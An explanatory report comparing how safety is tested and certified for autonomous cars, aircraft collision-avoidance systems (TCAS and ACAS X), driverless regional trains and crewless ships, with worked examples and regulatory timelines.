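In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the time, the school and the children nearby. The agency is also looking at how the system should behave in school zones, whether it keeps to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

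The statistics count this crash as one pedestrian injury, presumably one of the six that Waymo lists up to March 2026, compared with the 81 its benchmark predicts. That ratio is very good, but it doesn't show whether this car approached the school too fast.

A car's approach speed can matter more than how quickly it reacts. Suppose a child steps out 10 m ahead of a car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² (invented figures). From 15 mph the car stops in about 7 m. From 25 mph it needs 16 m and hits the child at about 19 mph. A test that begins when the child appears, such as a comparison with a model of an attentive driver, does not assess the approach speed. If the ADS and the model driver both arrive at 25 mph, both hit the child and the ADS gets a neutral score.

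A test for excessive speed has to begin earlier, when parked cars and a school are ahead but no child is in view yet. It should check whether the car could stop within the distance it can see. RSS has such a rule for places with poor visibility. The developer still has to decide how likely a child is to run out, and how much delay to accept on the many trips when none does.

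## Aircraft, trains and ships

An airliner in flight cannot stop to avoid a collision, as a slow-moving car can, and a train may need more than a kilometre to stop. A ship can slow down or turn, but navigation rules sometimes require it to hold its course and speed while another ship approaches. All three usually move in more orderly traffic than cars on city streets, and authorities check much of the equipment on aircraft and trains before it enters service.

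### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Assigned altitudes and air traffic control keep most aircraft apart. The last safeguard is an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilot how to avoid them, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, according to Lee and colleagues. Large aircraft have long carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its successors, the ACAS X family, include versions for airliners (Xa), unmanned aircraft (Xu) and helicopters (Xr).

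TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and, if they pass too close, compares a climb with a descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS issued an advisory to climb to one crew and an advisory to descend to the other. The first crew descended instead, on a controller's instructions, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it.

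ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a table computed in advance. Its designers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, with states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and penalties. In the version for airliners, the state has five variables: the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The actions are the 16 advisories listed in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), plus "clear of conflict". The probabilities allow for random accelerations and pilots who respond slowly. The penalty is very large for a near mid-air collision and small for an advisory, with more added if the system later strengthens or reverses the advisory.

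Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of the possible collision. With $k$ steps to go, the expected cost of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q_k(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q_{k-1}(s',a')$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and the sum is the average cost of what follows, provided the system acts as well as possible from then on.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty is 1,000 for a near collision and 10 for an advisory. An intruder is at the same altitude, and a climb or descent now would leave a 2% chance of a near collision, so the expected penalty for either is $10+20=30$. In a few seconds the intruder will have drifted up or down, and an advisory in the opposite direction will then leave only a 0.3% chance. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore $10+3=13$, so the system issues no advisory yet. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this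 kind of delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS, which has no equivalent.

The table can be small because a single variable, the time to go, represents all the horizontal motion. In 2012 the calculation covered up to 10 million states, took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a 300 MB table. ACAS Xu can also advise turns, which requires seven variables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). The networks that Reluplex verified were compressed versions of such a table.

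In flight, the sensors give only a probability $b(s)$ for each state, so the system averages the costs in the table and chooses the action with the lowest value of

$$\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

ACAS X weighs danger against needless alerts and sets no fixed limit on danger. The balance depends on the penalties chosen for each. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes 15 months of tuning in which the developers repeatedly simulated encounters and adjusted the logic.

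### Thirty billion simulated flight hours

The usual safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In Kochenderfer and colleagues' simulations, the ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for an early ACAS X, a reduction of 46%. (Their text gives 47% in one place and 54% in another.) They also report that ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts overall. But it issued more alerts than TCAS for aircraft landing on parallel runways (10,363 compared with 7,580). The designers had left parallel approaches out of the model used to compute the ACAS X table, which is optimal only for the traffic in that model.

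EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, later reported a larger test. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared the two systems in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Safety benefit when pilots follow their advisories | 16% to 24% greater |
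| Safety benefit when one pilot does not | About 47% greater |
| Number of advisories | About 60% lower |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | 85%, against 97% |

The second row covers cases like Überlingen, where the fixed assumptions of TCAS did the most harm. EUROCONTROL found that the apparent step backwards in the last row did not reduce safety, and that the aircraft in the encounters without an advisory converged very slowly. TCAS did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system.

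The worldwide jet fleet flies about 75 million hours a year, so it would need 400 years to fly the 30 billion hours simulated. EUROCONTROL generated the encounters with a statistical model fitted to 12 million hours of radar data, so it simulated about 2,500 hours for each hour recorded. The comparison therefore depends on the model's rare encounters being realistic, just as a crash estimate for cars depends on the tail of the traffic distribution. EUROCONTROL did not model future changes in traffic, so it recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service.

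Flight tests can check the simulator but cannot measure the collision risk. The developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters, then had airline pilots use the system for nine months, which revealed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed changes. Collisions in service are too rare to give a reliable estimate of the risk. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* puts the rate for jet airliners at one per 650 million flight hours, or about one every nine years. The most recent, between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025, happened even though TCAS worked as intended.

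### Certifying machine learning in aircraft

Regulators could assess ACAS X because its logic is fixed and open to inspection. Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, publish the logic as computer code, and organisations outside the design team often test it. Manufacturers then need approval for their equipment and for its installation in each type of aircraft.

A network that learns from examples fits this process badly. Under guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the Poisson rule for crash-free miles, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or 40 years of flying by the world's entire jet fleet. Engineers instead divide the system into parts, derive requirements for each and calculate how often independent parts would fail together.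 But requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned system, as the European aviation regulator points out (EASA, 2026).

EASA classifies aviation AI by the role people keep. Level 0 systems process information without a link to decisions, and Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems act under human oversight, while Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. A driverless taxi would be at Level 3.

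EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, they cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, but not Level 3 systems. EASA's framework calls for evidence that a system works within its declared operating conditions, that its data represent those conditions and that somebody will monitor it in service. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. A concept paper from June 2026 covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, but it is guidance rather than law.

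The technical standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish these joint guidelines in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed them as under development.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires AI to be shown to be safe before use, but it is not a certification standard. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems. According to the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, it had no draft policy on aircraft certification out for comment in late September 2026.

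### Obstacle detection for driverless trains

Trains do not steer, and signalling keeps them apart. Many driverless metros already run on track closed to the public. Regional lines have level crossings and unfenced track, so a driverless train there has to detect people, cars and fallen trees. Fraunhofer's *safe.trAIn* gives a shortage of railway staff as one reason for such trains.

Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so trains brake slowly. At 0.8 m/s², a train needs about 1,230 m to stop from 160 km/h, while a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 165 m. At 1,230 m, a person 1.8 m tall is about six pixels high in a camera image with 4,000 pixels across a 60° view. If the detector were reliable only up to 300 m, the train could stop in time from at most 79 km/h, even with no reaction time, although human drivers often cannot stop in time either.

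This makes it hard to say how good the detector must be. If it only has to match a driver, it may miss many obstacles. The strictest railway safety integrity level, SIL 4, corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Researchers who have tried to derive a target for obstacle detection have reached different results.

Suppose that once in every 10,000 hours (an invented figure), a train meets an obstacle that it could still stop for. To meet the SIL 4 limit, the detector could miss at most one such obstacle in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30,000 obstacles without a miss, and a fleet would need to run for 300 million hours to meet that many. Because so few cases are recorded, researchers look for other sources of data. In *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, Rosić, Stamenkovic and colleagues combined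 the available statistics with a survey of Serbian train drivers to assess which obstacles matter most. Drivers can describe what they saw and how they reacted, but their memories give only a rough idea of how often obstacles occur.

safe.trAIn (2025), a German research project on regional trains, assumed that only machine learning could do the job. It found no railway safety standard for AI-based perception and no established tools or processes, so it had to develop much of the safety argument itself. According to VDE, a German electrotechnical association that took part, the work included a safety architecture, a virtual test field and a concept for a safety case.

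*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which also uses a driverless regional train as its case study, shows how such an argument can work. Engineers list the known weaknesses of AI components, called safety concerns, and produce evidence that each is absent. For example, the training images might contain too few people on the track at dusk. The engineers could require the detector to find at least 99% of people at 400 m in that light, and stage 300 independent tests. If the detector missed nobody, they could claim with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement, but only for scenes like the staged ones. The argument also depends on the list being complete.

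The test results from safe.trAIn are limited to simulation. *safe.trAIn*, from the German standards institute DIN, reports that the project developed a fully automated system as a concept and validated it in the virtual test field. Simulation can supply any number of obstacles but, as with cars, simulation alone cannot show how often the detector would miss a real person.

### Collision avoidance at sea

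Ships follow the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which date from 1972. When two powered ships are on crossing courses, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. The other must at first hold its course and speed, so that its movements are predictable. It may act once the first ship is clearly failing to give way, and must act when the first ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The rules require action "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", but do not define either phrase numerically.

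A planner needs numbers. The usual starting point is the closest distance at which the ships will pass if neither changes course again,

$$d_{\min}=\min_{t\ge 0}\,\lVert r+vt\rVert$$

where $r$ is the position of the other ship relative to one's own and $v$ is its relative velocity. Suppose a ship heads north at 8 m/s. Another, 4 km to the east and 4 km to the north, heads west at the same speed. They will collide in 500 seconds, and the northbound ship must give way. If it turns 30° to starboard at once, it passes about 1,460 m from the other ship, behind its stern. If it waits 250 seconds, the same turn leaves 730 m. A planner that must keep 1,000 m away therefore has 158 seconds to begin this turn, but whether that counts as ample time depends on visibility, on nearby traffic and on what the other crew expects.

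The methods used for cars can conflict with the rules at sea. An optimiser that minimises the detour would choose a turn of about 20°, just enough to keep the ships 1,000 m apart, and might make it in several small steps. The regulations call for changes large enough for the other ship to notice, and discourage a series of small ones. A filter that assumes the worst about other traffic would turn too early on a ship that must hold its course, perhaps just as the other ship begins to give way. Developers can add these duties as constraints, but the duties apply to pairs of ships. With three ships, one may have to give way to the second and hold its course for the third, a conflict that people resolve by judgement.

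The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, the code applies to autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. It sets goals rather than detailed designs, and the overall goal is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that the master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even from ashore.

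Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a working group will plan a period of gathering experience from December 2026, and that work on a mandatory version of the code should continue in 2028. The IMO expects to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

### How they compare with road vehicles

| | Exposure data | Fallback | Failure target | Approval before service |
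|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Mileage published by Waymo but not its competitors | Brake or pull over | None agreed for missed road users | Depends on the country; self-certification in the US |
| Aircraft | Flight hours, radar tracks and broadcast advisories | Keep flying to a runway | About one catastrophic failure per billion hours | Aviation authority |
| Trains | Known routes and timetables, few recorded obstacles | Stop, often over a long distance | Disputed for obstacle detection | Railway authority |
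| Ships | Few crewless ships so far | Slow down or hold position | As safe as a conventional ship | Flag state; the autonomy code is voluntary |

Aviation has the strictest approval process, but operators of road fleets can test their safety predictions against outcomes much sooner. Waymo's fleet has already had enough injury crashes to measure a rate, whereas airliner collisions are so rare that it would take many decades to record enough of them to compare ACAS X with TCAS. Aviation partly makes up for this by sharing data. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an advisory to manoeuvre, it also broadcasts the advisory, and regulators and researchers collect these messages to look for faults. There is no comparable public record of driverless cars braking hard to avoid crashes.

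The fallback matters most for learned components. Signals usually protect a train that stops for a false alarm from the train behind, so more false alarms are acceptable from its detector than from a car's on a motorway, although frequent stops would make the timetable useless. A ship that stops still drifts, and other ships must avoid it. When ACAS Xa has no useful advice, a pilot can decide what to do, but an aircraft without a pilot needs another system to land it safely.
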